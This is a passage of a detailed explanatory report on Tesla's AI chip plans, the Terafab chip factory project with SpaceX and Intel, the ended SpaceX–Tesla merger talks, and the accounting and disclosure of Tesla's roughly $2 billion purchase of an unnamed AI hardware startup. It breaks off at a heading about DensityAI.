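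That version, which Musk called AI4.1 or AI4+, would use newer memory chips and have 32 gigabytes per processor, or 64 for the two processors in a car. Computing power and bandwidth would rise by only about 10%. Tesla could therefore fit a network twice as large into the car, but it would run more slowly. In the example above, doubling the network to 8 billion weights would lengthen each reasoning step from 18 milliseconds to about 32. The extra memory would help more if Tesla used it to store several specialised networks and ran only the one it needed. AI4.1 is separate from "AI4.5", a computer Tesla had quietly put into some 2026 Model Ys, which Electrek called a stopgap for the late AI5.

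Whether AI4 was enough for unsupervised driving was still in dispute. Musk was confident that it was, but he had once been equally confident about Hardware 3. A July 2025 post on the chip industry forum SemiWiki reported second-hand that Jim Keller, who led the design of Tesla's first car chip, thought unsupervised driving would need five to ten times AI4's performance. Tesla has since produced some evidence against that estimate. By late April 2026, its Robotaxis were carrying passengers without a safety driver in parts of Austin, Dallas and Houston, all on AI4. But Tesla had checked those limited areas beforehand, and customers still had to supervise their own cars everywhere.

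The case for giving AI5 to the robot is simpler. Optimus has to keep working when it loses its connection, so Musk wanted it to have enough intelligence on board to work for several hours without instructions from a larger AI. It also has to handle more kinds of tasks than a car. But Optimus production was due to start in July or August 2026, about a year before Tesla expected AI5 in volume, so the first robots would need an older chip.

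Tesla had planned to use AI5 in data centres since at least October 2025, when Musk said the company would deliberately order too many of the chips and install the surplus there. By April, data centres had become one of AI5's two main uses, and the only large one Tesla could be sure of, because Optimus output was so uncertain.

### AI6 and Dojo 3

AI6 was to be the larger part of Musk's plan for a single family of chips. He expected it to perform about twice as well as AI5, and SamMobile (2026) reported that it would correct compromises Tesla had made in AI5's design and use a newer type of memory. Samsung was to make it on its 2-nanometre process. SamMobile also mentioned an AI6.5. AI7 would follow, and Musk said in a post quoted by IT Brief New Zealand that it would be "more adventurous" and need different factories.

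The schedule was uncertain. In the same post, from late 2025, Musk said he hoped for volume production of AI6 in mid-2028. Electrek reported in spring 2026 that trouble with Samsung's yields had delayed the chip by about six months, to the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Musk had also proposed a new chip design every nine months, a pace that Electrek called unheard of for major redesigns. For AI5, nine months passed just between his announcement that the design was finished and its tape-out.

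Dojo 3 was at a much earlier stage. In a post on 15 April, Musk listed it with AI6 among the chips "in work", and Tesla's presentation said development was continuing, with the aim of making training cheaper over time. On the earnings call the same day as the presentation, Musk said only that the team had "begun to discuss ideas" for it. This is the most specific of the three descriptions, and it means Dojo 3 did not yet have a design.

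It was also unclear what kind of machine Dojo 3 would be. In July 2025, Musk had suggested using one chip for both jobs, with two in each car or robot and perhaps five to twelve on a server board. Tom's Hardware thought Dojo 3 and AI6 might at least share an instruction set, the basic commands a chip can carry out. Tesla's programmers could then write much of their software once for both.

A shared chip would avoid the first Dojo's memory shortage because AI5 and AI6 come with plenty of memory attached. Tesla initially could not supply the D1s with data fast enough to keep them busy, and had to design extra boards with another custom chip to fix this, according to TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*.

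They would lack Dojo's main strength, its fast links between chips, which let each D1 exchange 8 terabytes of data a second with its neighbours. The only outside link Musk named on AI5 is PCIe, the standard connection inside a PC, which typically carries about a hundredth as much. That is enough for a car but not for a large training run, so Tesla would have to add faster links to AI6 or give Dojo 3 a different chip.

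An inference chip can still do part of the training work. In reinforcement learning, which Tesla uses heavily, the network drives through simulated traffic many times and the training software rewards good results. The simulated driving is inference, so AI4 or AI5 chips could handle it while Nvidia processors adjust the network's weights. Tesla already uses both kinds of chip together and may divide the work this way, though Musk has not said how it does so.

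### Tesla's chips or Nvidia's

Musk's main argument for a custom chip is that Tesla has only one customer to satisfy. Nvidia has to serve thousands, whose different networks and number formats require more blocks on a chip, and each extra block needs connections to the others. He compared these connections to highways that a designer has to make wide everywhere without knowing where traffic will go. Tesla knows its own software, so it can leave out blocks and make the connections narrower. The softmax circuit shows the benefit of having chip and software engineers work together, because the software team could identify the exact operation slowing AI4 down.

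Musk's figures for the resulting advantage don't quite match. He told shareholders that AI5 would draw a third of Blackwell's power and cost a tenth as much to make. TweakTown reported in April that one AI5 would match Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, and that two might rival a Blackwell. If so, two AI5s would do the work of one Blackwell with two-thirds of the power and at a fifth of the cost. AI5 would then be 1.5 times as good per watt and five times as good per dollar, about half of what Musk had claimed in October.

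A fivefold cost advantage would still be large, and part of it is easy to believe. A Blackwell processor joins two chips of nearly the full reticle size and uses expensive stacked memory, while AI5 is one chip of half that size with ordinary memory. Tesla also pays Nvidia's profit margin when it buys a Blackwell. The performance claim is less certain because it applies only to Tesla's own networks. Musk said AI5 is "not meant to be a general-purpose chip", according to Just Auto.

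AI4 is the best example of how specialisation can also go wrong. Tesla designed its accelerator around the networks of the late 2010s, and when transformers replaced them, the chip needed 40 steps for an operation that nobody had planned for. AI5 fixes that problem by fitting the hardware to the networks of 2025. A design takes years to reach customers and stays in a car for a decade or more, so Tesla is betting that its software will not change as much again. Nvidia's more general chips waste some silicon but handle unexpected changes in software better.

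Nvidia also had a comparable car chip on sale much sooner. According to Electrek's comparison, its Thor chip has been in production since 2025 and performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. AI5, which Tesla did not expect in volume until 2027, would be roughly as fast by Musk's ratio, though manufacturers count peak operations in different ways. AI5's clearest advantage would be memory bandwidth, at about 1,100 gigabytes a second by Musk's ratio, against 273 for Thor.

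Other companies have also chosen to develop custom chips. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, presented its own car processor at that year's Hot Chips conference. Musk said in October that Tesla was "not about to replace" Nvidia's hardware and would use it alongside Tesla's own chips.

The cost per chip depends mostly on volume, because a company pays for a design once, however many chips it makes. If AI5 cost $500 million to develop, putting two in each of the 1.65 million vehicles Tesla built in 2025 would bring the design cost down to about $150 a chip in a single year. Spread over 100,000 chips in data centres, it would be $5,000 each. That could still be worthwhile if they replaced Nvidia processors costing tens of thousands of dollars, but it leaves much less room for delays or disappointing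 performance. By keeping AI4 in its cars, Tesla put off the only use certain to need millions of AI5s. Musk's prediction that AI5 would become one of the most produced AI chips ever then came to depend on Optimus.

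## March to December 2026: Tesla's plan to make its own chips

Tesla had always paid other companies to manufacture the chips it designed. In March 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would start making chips itself, together with SpaceX. Tesla is building a research factory beside its car plant in Austin, where engineers will try out ways of making chips. A far larger factory, Terafab, is planned for rural Grimes County, north-west of Houston, and is supposed to produce chips in volume.

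Reports often confuse the research factory with Terafab. The Next Web's *Tesla raises 2026 capex to $25 billion* (2026), for example, calls the research factory a "Terafab". Musk caused some of this confusion. At the launch in Austin on 21 March, he said the companies would build Terafab there and begin with an "advanced technology fab" (a fab is a chip factory), according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026). SpaceX and Tesla didn't confirm the Grimes County site until August.

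| | Research factory | Terafab |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Tesla's Austin campus | Gibbons Creek, Grimes County |
| Purpose | Testing designs and manufacturing methods | Volume production |
| Stated capacity | A few thousand wafers a month | 100,000 wafers a month at first, perhaps 1 million later |
| Cost estimate | About $3 billion | More than $16.8 billion for the first phase, up to $119 billion in all |
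| Who pays | Tesla | SpaceX for the initial phase, according to Musk; the rest undecided |
| State of construction | Ground broken in April, foundation work by summer | Scheduled construction period began on 1 December |

### The research factory

On Tesla's April earnings call, Musk gave the cost and capacity of the research factory. Xebec (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Tesla Earnings Call*, a post on the SemiWiki forum. Musk wanted to test "new physics" for making chips, and he called some of the ideas long shots. He also wanted to test whether a method that works once will keep working in production, and he said this requires making a few thousand wafers a month.

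Tesla said in August that it had broken ground on the factory in April. It is paying for the factory out of its capital budget. Musk expects a first working test chip in May or June 2027, according to Cherney's Reuters report, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (2026).

That chip will contain only SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Manufacturers often start with SRAM because its grid of identical cells makes it easy to see where a process is failing. The chip would be useless in a robot, so Tesla will depend on outside foundries through 2027 even if the research factory stays on schedule.

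### Terafab

Terafab takes its name from its target of one terawatt of computing a year. AI companies often measure computing by the electricity it uses, so meeting the target would mean making enough chips each year to draw a trillion watts. Musk put the world's current output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts a year, a fiftieth of the target.

The building would have 100 million square feet of floor space, more than five times as much as the world's largest building today, according to *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026). Electrek reported a first target of 100,000 wafers a month and a maximum of 1 million. Musk also spoke of making 100 to 200 billion chips a year. Even at 1 million wafers a month, making 100 billion chips would require more than 8,000 from every wafer, each smaller than nine square millimetres. AI5 is about 430 square millimetres, so he can't have meant chips of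 that kind.

The published costs cover different parts of the project. A Grimes County notice from May put the initial phases at $55 billion and the complete factory at up to $119 billion. The companies' August announcement and the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) put the first phase alone at more than $16.8 billion. SpaceX committed to the county to invest much less, at least $5 billion by the end of 2030. It also agreed to pay $20 million a year and create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035. In return, it will pay no county property tax on the new buildings and equipment for ten years.

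### Logic, memory and packaging under one roof

Several factories, usually owned by different companies, make an ordinary AI chip. A mask shop supplies the masks, and a foundry such as TSMC makes the logic, the part that calculates. A company such as Micron makes the memory chips in a different kind of factory, because main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tall, narrow capacitor, while logic needs very fast transistors under many layers of wiring. A packaging plant, often in another country, then joins the pieces. Samsung does all these jobs, but on separate production lines.

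Tesla wants to do all these steps in one building in Austin, and the companies also plan to combine logic, memory and packaging at Terafab. Taneja said the research factory would make its own masks, to give engineers a "quick iteration loop". They could change a design, make new masks, print the chip, package it with memory, test it and start again without waiting for another company.

The time this would save depends on what causes the delays now. Tesla waited four months for the first samples of its 2019 car chip. Most of such a wait is spent inside the foundry, and only a small part on transport between sites. A modern wafer goes through a thousand or more steps and often queues for the next machine. The queues are long because foundries keep their expensive machines as busy as possible. In the simplest textbook model, a job waits 19 times as long as it takes to process if the machine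 is busy 95% of the time, but only as long as it takes to process if the machine is busy half the time.

A research factory can leave machines idle so that experiments move quickly, and this may matter more than having everything in one building. The single building should help most with problems that involve several parts at once, such as memory that overheats when it sits on top of a processor, because engineers could change the memory, the processor and the package together.

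The same arrangement makes less sense for Terafab. In volume production, cost per chip matters more than how quickly a single wafer is finished, and Terafab would have to become good at making both memory and logic chips, which few companies have managed.

### Intel's part

Intel joined the project on 7 April. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wrote on X that Intel's ability to design, make and package fast chips at scale would help Terafab reach its target (McLaughlin, 2026, *Intel to Join SpaceX, xAI, and Tesla’s Terafab Project in Texas*). Two weeks later Musk said Terafab planned to use Intel's 14A process, a 1.4-nanometre node. Intel was still developing the process, but Musk expected it to be fairly mature by the time Terafab needed it.

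A 14A transistor consists of thin sheets of silicon, each wrapped in the gate, the part that switches the current on and off. This design lets less current leak through when the transistor is off. 14A also delivers power from the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. Intel calls this PowerDirect, and it makes chips more efficient by steadying their voltage (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after price disagreements*).

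In October the companies had still not said how they would work together. Intel could license 14A to Terafab and train its staff, or make some of the chips in its own factories. Musk said that month that he had also discussed cooperation with TSMC, but later said Terafab was committed to running its factory itself. That makes a licence from Intel more likely. But SpaceX had warned investors before its June stock market listing that the partners had not finalised financial terms or intellectual property rights, and that both Tesla and Intel were free to leave.

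Intel has good reason to stay because it told investors in 2025 that it might abandon 14A if it could not find a large outside customer. It expected the first customers to commit designs to the process between late 2026 and mid-2027, according to Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*. Terafab would therefore be copying a process that has very little production history and that Intel might still be correcting.

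### Does Tesla need its own factory?

"We just anticipate hitting a wall if we don't make chips ourselves," Musk said in April, as quoted in IndustryWeek's *Tesla Capex Plans Balloon by Another $5 Billion* (2026). He denied that he wanted the factory as leverage over Tesla's suppliers. Tesla gave the same reason in its presentation to shareholders that day, saying it expected to need more chips than the industry's existing and planned factories could make.

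Musk expects to need 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips a year on Earth and about a terawatt in space. Manufacturing Dive reports that about 20% of Terafab's output is for use on Earth, including in Tesla's driving software and Optimus. One AI5 may draw about 330 watts, based on Musk's comparison with Nvidia's Blackwell. If so, 200 gigawatts is about 600 million chips, enough for 300 million robots a year with two chips each. Tesla's two planned Optimus lines would make 11 million. Data centres could use some of the rest, but Musk has not said how many chips he wants for them.

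AI5's size gives a rough idea of the factory space that Tesla's own products would need. About 130 chips of that size fit on a standard wafer, and about 85 of them would work without defects at the illustrative rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The table assumes two AI5s in every car and robot, although Tesla plans to keep the older AI4 in its cars for now.

| Products made in a year | AI5 chips | Wafers a month |
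|---|---|---|
| 1.65 million cars, as in 2025 | 3.3 million | 3,000 |
| The same cars and 1 million robots | 5.3 million | 5,000 |
| The same cars and 11 million robots | 25 million | 25,000 |
| One terawatt of chips | 3 billion | 3 million |

With the first Optimus line at full capacity, Tesla would need about 5,000 wafers a month, not much more than its research factory is supposed to handle. With both lines at full capacity, it would need a quarter of Terafab's initial capacity. Making one terawatt of AI5s would take three times Terafab's maximum capacity. However, Musk wants the chips used in space to run hotter, so he would need fewer of them to reach a terawatt.

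Almost all of the shortage Musk predicts therefore comes from satellites. In April he said the existing industry could not possibly keep up with those. But on its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said it had decided to use only Nvidia hardware in its AI computers, including the Starmind satellites it expects to start launching in 2027. Terafab chips would go into later versions.

Musk's argument is stronger for memory, which the table leaves out. If each AI5 has 144 gigabytes, as his statements imply, 25 million chips a year would need 3.6 billion gigabytes, very roughly a tenth of world memory production in 2024. Tesla would compete for that memory with every company that builds AI data centres.

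Foundries are also expanding. TSMC has finished its second factory in Arizona and plans to start volume production there in the second half of 2027. It is building a third and developing a fourth, and has pledged a total of $265 billion to the site. Samsung's Texas plant was short of orders until Tesla signed its contract in 2025, so a customer willing to commit years ahead could evidently get capacity then.

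That may have become harder since. Much of TSMC's new capacity will go to other customers, and Intel said in April 2026 that chip supply was struggling to keep up with demand. Tesla could still pay a foundry in advance to reserve production, which would probably be cheaper and quicker than building a factory.

### Time, skill and equipment

On a SpaceX earnings call on 20 October, Musk said that Terafab aimed for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called this schedule "insanely fast" and put "big error bars" on it. Cherney notes that an advanced logic factory in the United States can take three years or more to build. TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Terafab's tax agreement with a local school district lists a construction period from December 2026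 to the end of 2028, so Musk's earliest date falls before construction is due to end.

A closer comparison is Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that is also trying to enter advanced chipmaking with technology from another company, IBM. Rapidus began construction in September 2023 and planned mass production for 2027, about four years later, while Musk is allowing about two years.

A finished factory can still produce mostly defective chips, because small errors add up over so many steps. If a wafer goes through a thousand steps and each succeeds for 99.9% of chips, only 37% of the chips will work. At 99.99% per step, 90% will. Manufacturers raise the success rate by tracking down faults for months or years, and much of what they learn is specific to their own machines.

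Musk has no background in making chips, but he can hire people who do. Zafar (2026) reports in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* that Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel and ran factories in Arizona, has joined the project. Intel could supply many more experienced people if it commits to doing so.

Equipment may also delay the project. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. When an analyst asked on the October call whether SpaceX had ordered any, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* interprets this to mean that the suppliers have expedited shipments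 for Terafab.

Faster deliveries to Terafab would not necessarily produce more chips worldwide. ASML can make only a limited number of machines a year, so sending one to Terafab may mean that TSMC, Samsung or Intel has to wait longer. An experienced foundry would probably get more working chips from that machine in the first few years.

### Sharing Terafab with SpaceX

A chip factory costs nearly as much to own when idle as when busy. TSMC can fill a gap left by one customer with orders from another, but Terafab is being built for two companies that share a chief executive and many forecasts. If Optimus and the satellites are both late, Terafab will have few chips to make.

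Terafab's expected returns already look thin. Hong quotes applications for school tax relief in which the company behind the project wrote that, without the relief, its return would fall below its required minimum and it would probably build outside Texas, for example in Arizona. The company had an incentive to write this because it was seeking the relief.

SpaceX can afford the first phase more easily than Tesla. It had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June and spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in the second quarter, more than the $16.8 billion planned for the whole first phase. Musk had assigned that phase to SpaceX in April, but in August SpaceX described it as an investment by both companies. The governor's office named only SpaceX as the builder and gave it a $30 million grant.

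The companies have not published a formula for dividing the chips either. The March plan had two factories, one making a chip for Tesla's cars and robots and the other a chip for SpaceX's data centres in space, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin*. If Tesla took all of the 20% of output meant for Earth and paid the same share of the costs, it would owe about $3.4 billion for the first phase and $24 billion for a complete $119 billion factory. The larger sum is close to Tesla's capital budget for 2026. Tesla could instead buy chips from Terafab as an ordinary customer, in which case its costs would depend mainly on the price of the chips.

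Any such terms create a conflict of interest for Musk. He runs both companies but has a much larger stake in SpaceX, so he gains if Tesla pays more than its fair share. Tesla owns less than 1% of SpaceX, so its shareholders would recover very little of that money. Musk acknowledged in April that independent directors would have to review any agreement. In May SpaceX told investors that the two companies had agreed only on a general framework.

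### The merger talks

A merger would have removed most of this problem, because one company would own the factory and all its chips. On the October call, Musk revealed that SpaceX and Tesla were discussing one. He said they had a lot to gain from cooperating on "super-intelligent software, chip design, the Terafab". Special committees of the two boards negotiated the terms.

On 7 December both companies disclosed in regulatory filings that the talks had ended. Tesla wrote that the committees had failed to agree on terms, including the valuation. CNBC's sources said the talks had focused on a premium of 10% to 30% over Tesla's share price. Deutscher calculates that this would have valued Tesla at $1.63 trillion to $1.92 trillion.

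People outside the talks offered other explanations. The investment bank William Blair suggested that the companies may have expected regulators to block the deal, given SpaceX's defence contracts and Tesla's business in China. Jon McNeill, a former Tesla executive, thought concerns about corporate governance may have contributed. He and the investment bank Yorkville Ives said a merger could still happen later.

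Until then, Tesla and SpaceX need contracts that a merger would have made unnecessary. The contracts have to specify how much each company pays for Terafab, how many chips each receives and at what price, and who owns any manufacturing methods that Tesla develops in Austin at its own expense. They also have to specify who bears the loss if one company orders fewer chips than it planned.

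## April to October 2026: the terms of the startup purchase

While Tesla and SpaceX were still working out who would pay for Terafab, Tesla agreed to buy the AI hardware startup and completed the purchase in under three months. Almost everything known about the terms comes from two short passages in Tesla's quarterly reports.

In April, Tesla disclosed the purchase in a single sentence in a note on "subsequent events", which covers events between the end of a quarter and the filing of its report. About $1.8 billion of the $2 billion that Tesla might pay depended on "service conditions and/or performance milestones". People meet a service condition by staying in their jobs for an agreed time. Tesla tied the milestones to the "successful deployment" of the startup's technology but did not define deployment or give a deadline. Gizmodo's *Tesla Reveals Mysterious $2 Billion AI Hardware Deal in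 SEC Filing* (2026) reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The second passage, in the July report, gave the final figures, which Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* (2026) quotes. The Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026) reported the same total price on 23 July.

| | Agreement in April | Completed purchase |
|---|---|---|
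| Total in stock and awards | Up to $2.00 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Conditional part | About $1.8 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Unconditional part | About $0.2 billion | $0.22 billion |

The April total was a maximum, so the later figure could be slightly lower without the two sides having renegotiated. Almost nine-tenths of the payment was conditional in both versions.

Electrek saw the signs of an "acqui-hire", in which one company buys another mainly to employ its staff. The service conditions fit that description, but the deployment milestones suggest that Tesla also wanted the technology to work in its products, since service conditions alone could have kept the staff.

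### Why most of the price counts as pay

Tesla called the deal an "asset acquisition" and assigned $222 million to a patent and related technology, probably because of US accounting rules.

Accounting for the purchase starts with separating the price from pay. Suppose a founder sells a startup and will receive shares only after working for the buyer for four more years, losing them if they leave early. Accounting rules treat those shares as pay for that work, even if the contract calls them part of the price. Tesla's report describes the performance-based awards as stock-based compensation, so Tesla evidently treated them as pay.

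Subtracting the conditional $1.73 billion from the $1.95 billion leaves a price of about $220 million, which matches the $222 million that Tesla assigned to the patent and technology.

Next, the buyer has to decide whether it has bought a business or just assets. If nearly all the value lies in a single asset or a group of similar ones, the deal counts as an asset acquisition under the rules. This applies even if the buyer takes over the whole company and its employees, so the term does not mean that Tesla bought only a patent.

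The order of the steps matters because, if Tesla had counted the full $1.95 billion as the price, most of it would have exceeded the value of the patent and technology. Tesla would have had to record the excess as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any particular asset. The deal would also probably have counted as the purchase of a business.

The buyer records the assets at the price it paid and charges that cost against profit over their useful life. If Tesla expects to use the technology for five years, the charge will be about $44 million a year.

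The $222 million that Tesla recorded for the purchase mostly reflects how the two sides divided the payment. Electrek made it sound like an appraisal by writing that Tesla had assigned "just $222 million of hard value" to the deal. If the two sides had agreed on $500 million without conditions, Tesla would have recorded about $500 million for the same patent and technology.

The startup's outside investors may also have received no more than $222 million, because an investor who does not work for Tesla can't meet a service condition. If all the conditional awards went to staff, the investors shared the $222 million with any employees who also received unconditional stock.

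### When the awards become an expense

Tesla spreads the expense of awards that depend only on staying in a job evenly over the required period. If it promises an engineer shares worth $10 million for staying four years, it records an expense of $2.5 million a year.

If the shares also depend on the technology being deployed, Tesla records no expense until deployment becomes probable. It then immediately records the part of the cost for the time already worked and spreads the rest over the time remaining. If deployment never happens, the engineer gets no shares and Tesla never records the expense.

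Tesla's reported profits could fall substantially for a while if it decides that the technology will probably be deployed. If the whole $1.73 billion depends on deployment, the staff must work for four years, and Tesla makes that decision after one year, it would record about $433 million immediately and about $108 million in each of the next 12 quarters. Tesla's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $718 million, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Tencent. The immediate charge would have reduced that profit by 60%.

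For the second quarter, Tesla recorded no expense for the performance-based awards because it judged their conditions "improbable". That statement covers only awards with performance conditions, though Electrek took it to mean that Tesla had recorded nothing for the entire $1.73 billion. Tesla would already be recording an expense for any awards that depend only on service, but the phrase "and/or" leaves open how large those awards are.

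### What "improbable" means

Electrek called it unusual for a company to agree to pay up to $2 billion and then describe the milestones as improbable. It wrote that Tesla was "all but conceding" that the purchase might not work out.

"Improbable" has a broader meaning in the accounting rules for stock awards than in everyday English. It covers any condition that isn't likely to be met, and accountants often take "likely" to mean a chance of at least about 70%. Tesla could believe that deployment had a 60% chance and still have to call it improbable.

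For example, Tesla gave Musk a pay award in 2018 that depended on its market value and on revenue and profit targets. For years Tesla classed some of these targets as not probable in its accounts, but it later met enough of them for the entire award to vest.

Tesla knew more about the technology than anyone outside the company, yet it could not say in its accounts that successful deployment was likely. This isn't surprising, because it had owned the startup for less than three months, and new hardware must be designed, tested and produced before anyone can deploy it. That judgement also helped Tesla by keeping the expense out of its second-quarter results. Tesla has to review the judgement every quarter.

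Buying a doubtful technology can also make sense if most of the payment depends on success. Suppose the technology has a 40% chance of being deployed, and the full $1.73 billion depends on deployment. Tesla would pay $222 million if the technology failed and $1.95 billion if it worked, or about $0.9 billion on average. Shareholders would lose relatively little if it failed, and would pay the high price only if Tesla was already using the technology.

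### How much the deal dilutes shareholders

When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. Tesla has not announced how many shares the startup's owners and staff will receive, but the price gives a good estimate.

At Tesla's closing share price of $386.47 on 21 October, the deal's $1.95 billion is about 5 million shares. Tesla had 3.95 billion shares on 15 October, so the deal would dilute shareholders by about 0.13%. The unconditional part alone is about 0.6 million shares, which would dilute them by 0.015%.

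The total of 3.95 billion shares includes about 424 million that Tesla issued to Musk under a 2025 performance award and that he may never earn. Excluding them raises the dilution only to 0.14%. For comparison, Tesla issued 4 million shares to its employees in the first quarter of 2026.

Tesla's share count rose by about 198 million in the first half of 2026. Musk's pay caused almost all of the increase, but Electrek noted it while presenting the purchase as part of a "stock-fueled buying spree". It complained that shareholders were "diluting themselves by hundreds of millions of shares" to fund deals they couldn't evaluate.

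Musk's 2018 award consisted of options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A Delaware court had struck the award down, so in August 2025 Tesla's board gave him an interim award of 96 million shares. He gave those up in April 2026 because the 2018 award had been reinstated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tesla's *Form S-8* (2026) registered the 303,960,630 shares that the options covered. Electrek reported that Musk exercised all the options on 16 June, for a paper gain of about $116 billion.

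Musk received 286,428,773 restricted shares from the award, about 17.5 million fewer than the options covered, according to an ownership filing (Tesla, 2026). At that day's closing price of $404.66, the difference was worth exactly what he owed for exercising the options at $23.34 each, so he evidently paid with shares instead of cash.

The table shows how Tesla's share count changed between the dates given in its first-quarter and third-quarter reports.

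| | Millions of shares |
|---|---|
| Total on 16 April 2026 | 3,755.7 |
| Shares from Musk's 2018 award | +286.4 |
| Interim award that Musk gave up | −96.0 |
| All other changes, including staff awards and the startup purchase | +6.6 |
| Total on 15 October 2026 | 3,952.8 |

Musk's two awards added 190.4 million shares, about 96% of the first-half increase. Investors could also anticipate most of this, because Tesla's diluted share count, which accounts for unexercised options, was already 304 million higher than its basic count in the first quarter.

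The last change in the table also suggests how much Tesla had paid for the startup by October. If Tesla had issued all of the roughly 5 million shares, only about 1.6 million would be left for its employees over six months, compared with the 4 million they received in the first quarter alone. Tesla had therefore probably issued few of the conditional shares, as the terms suggest.

Electrek also reported that Tesla's stock-based compensation rose about 80% in the first half of 2026, to $2.18 billion. The startup's performance-based awards contributed nothing to that total.

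### Tesla's earlier acquisitions

Tesla had rarely made a purchase this large. In 2019 it spent $96 million on several smaller acquisitions, mainly to get the companies' technology and staff. Electrek compared the deal with that total, but wrongly said the total included the German engineering company Grohmann and parts of Maxwell Technologies, a maker of energy storage components. Tesla bought Grohmann in 2017, and it paid about $200 million in stock for Maxwell.

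The startup's maximum price is therefore more than six times what Tesla spent on acquisitions in 2019, not 20 times. The unconditional part of the price, $222 million, is about what Tesla paid for Maxwell.

Tesla's only earlier purchase on a similar scale was the solar company SolarCity in 2016, for which it issued shares worth about $2.1 billion. Tesla was much smaller then, so those shares diluted its existing shareholders by about 7%, more than 50 times as much as the startup purchase would. Tesla also could not have kept the SolarCity deal secret, because SolarCity was a listed company and both companies' shareholders voted on it.

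SolarCity is also one reason some investors are suspicious of an unnamed seller. Musk was its chairman and two of his cousins had founded it, according to *Tesla acquires AI hardware company amid AI, robotics efforts*. Shareholders sued over the purchase, arguing that Tesla had rescued a failing company for Musk's benefit, but he won the case.

Tesla's most recent acquisition before 2026 was Wiferion, a wireless charging startup that it bought in 2023 and later sold.

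### The dispute over disclosure

Electrek argued that investors have a right to know what they are paying for. It also noted that Tesla discussed its $2 billion investment in SpaceX at length in the April shareholder letter but left out a purchase of the same size. In July it asked which company Tesla had bought and why it was worth up to $2 billion.

Electrek overstated some of its complaints. It described the April sentence as buried behind the management discussion, but the sentence is on the page before that discussion begins. Companies usually put subsequent events at or near the end of their notes. In July, Electrek also listed the SpaceX investment among deals that Tesla had disclosed in a single vague sentence, which contradicts its own April article.

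Tesla also had to explain the SpaceX investment more fully than the startup purchase, because Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, and US companies must disclose significant dealings with their own executives and directors. Tesla's April sentence about the startup mentions no connection to its executives or directors.

Electrek accepted that Tesla might have good reasons for its silence. In April the deal wasn't complete and could still have fallen through. Tesla might also have wanted to hide its plans from competitors, who could learn from the startup's name which technology it was working on. Only the second reason could still apply after the deal closed, and secrecy about the name becomes less useful once former colleagues and recruiters can find out where the startup's employees now work.

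### What US rules require

Under US securities law, a company must generally disclose a material fact only if a specific rule requires it or if silence would make something else the company has said misleading. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding how to vote. Courts apply much the same test to decisions about buying and selling shares. For an event that may not happen, they consider both its probability and its likely size.

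Several specific rules might have applied to the startup purchase.

| Event | When the rule applies | Tesla's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Buying assets | The price is more than 10% of the buyer's total assets, or about $14 billion for Tesla in March | At most $2 billion |
| Selling unregistered shares | The sale is at least 1% of existing shares, or about 38 million for Tesla in April | About 5 million |
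| Signing an agreement outside the ordinary course of business | The agreement is material | Open to argument |

In each case, the company must file a public report within four business days. Tesla's purchase was far below the two numerical thresholds. It was also too small to require a shareholder vote under the rules of Nasdaq, where Tesla's shares trade. A vote is generally required only when a company pays for an acquisition by issuing new shares equal to at least 20% of its existing shares, or 5% if an insider has a substantial interest in the target.

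Whether the agreement was material depends partly on what the $1.95 billion is compared with. It is 0.13% of Tesla's stock market value in October, which was about $1.5 trillion, and 1.4% of Tesla's total assets in March, but four times its first-quarter profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission's staff also warn companies not to rely on percentages alone, because a small sum can matter if, for example, it hides a change in a company's performance.

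Critics can draw one argument from Tesla's decision to disclose the deal. Accounting rules require a company to disclose a subsequent event of this kind if omitting it would make its financial statements misleading. Tesla may have accepted that the deal was important enough to meet this test, though a cautious company might also disclose a smaller one.

The accounting treatment also affected how much Tesla had to disclose. A US company that makes a material purchase of a business has to name the business, describe it and give the main reasons for buying it. Those requirements do not apply to an asset acquisition. By counting most of the payment as future pay, Tesla probably avoided recording a large amount of goodwill and having to name the startup.

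Tesla therefore probably complied with the rules, assuming it classified the deal correctly and that no insider had an interest in the startup. It could have named the startup anyway. Shareholders had little reason to worry about the dilution, but without the name they couldn't check whether an insider had an interest in the deal or judge whether the technology could do what Tesla needed.

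## Which company Tesla bought, and how its technology was expected to fit

Tesla did not identify the company or its technology in either the April filing that disclosed the deal or the July filing that reported its completion. Speculation has centred on DensityAI, a startup founded by former leaders of Tesla's Dojo training-chip programme. Reports from August and September 2026 make it very unlikely that Tesla bought DensityAI, and no sound case for another company has emerged.

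### The case for DensityAI

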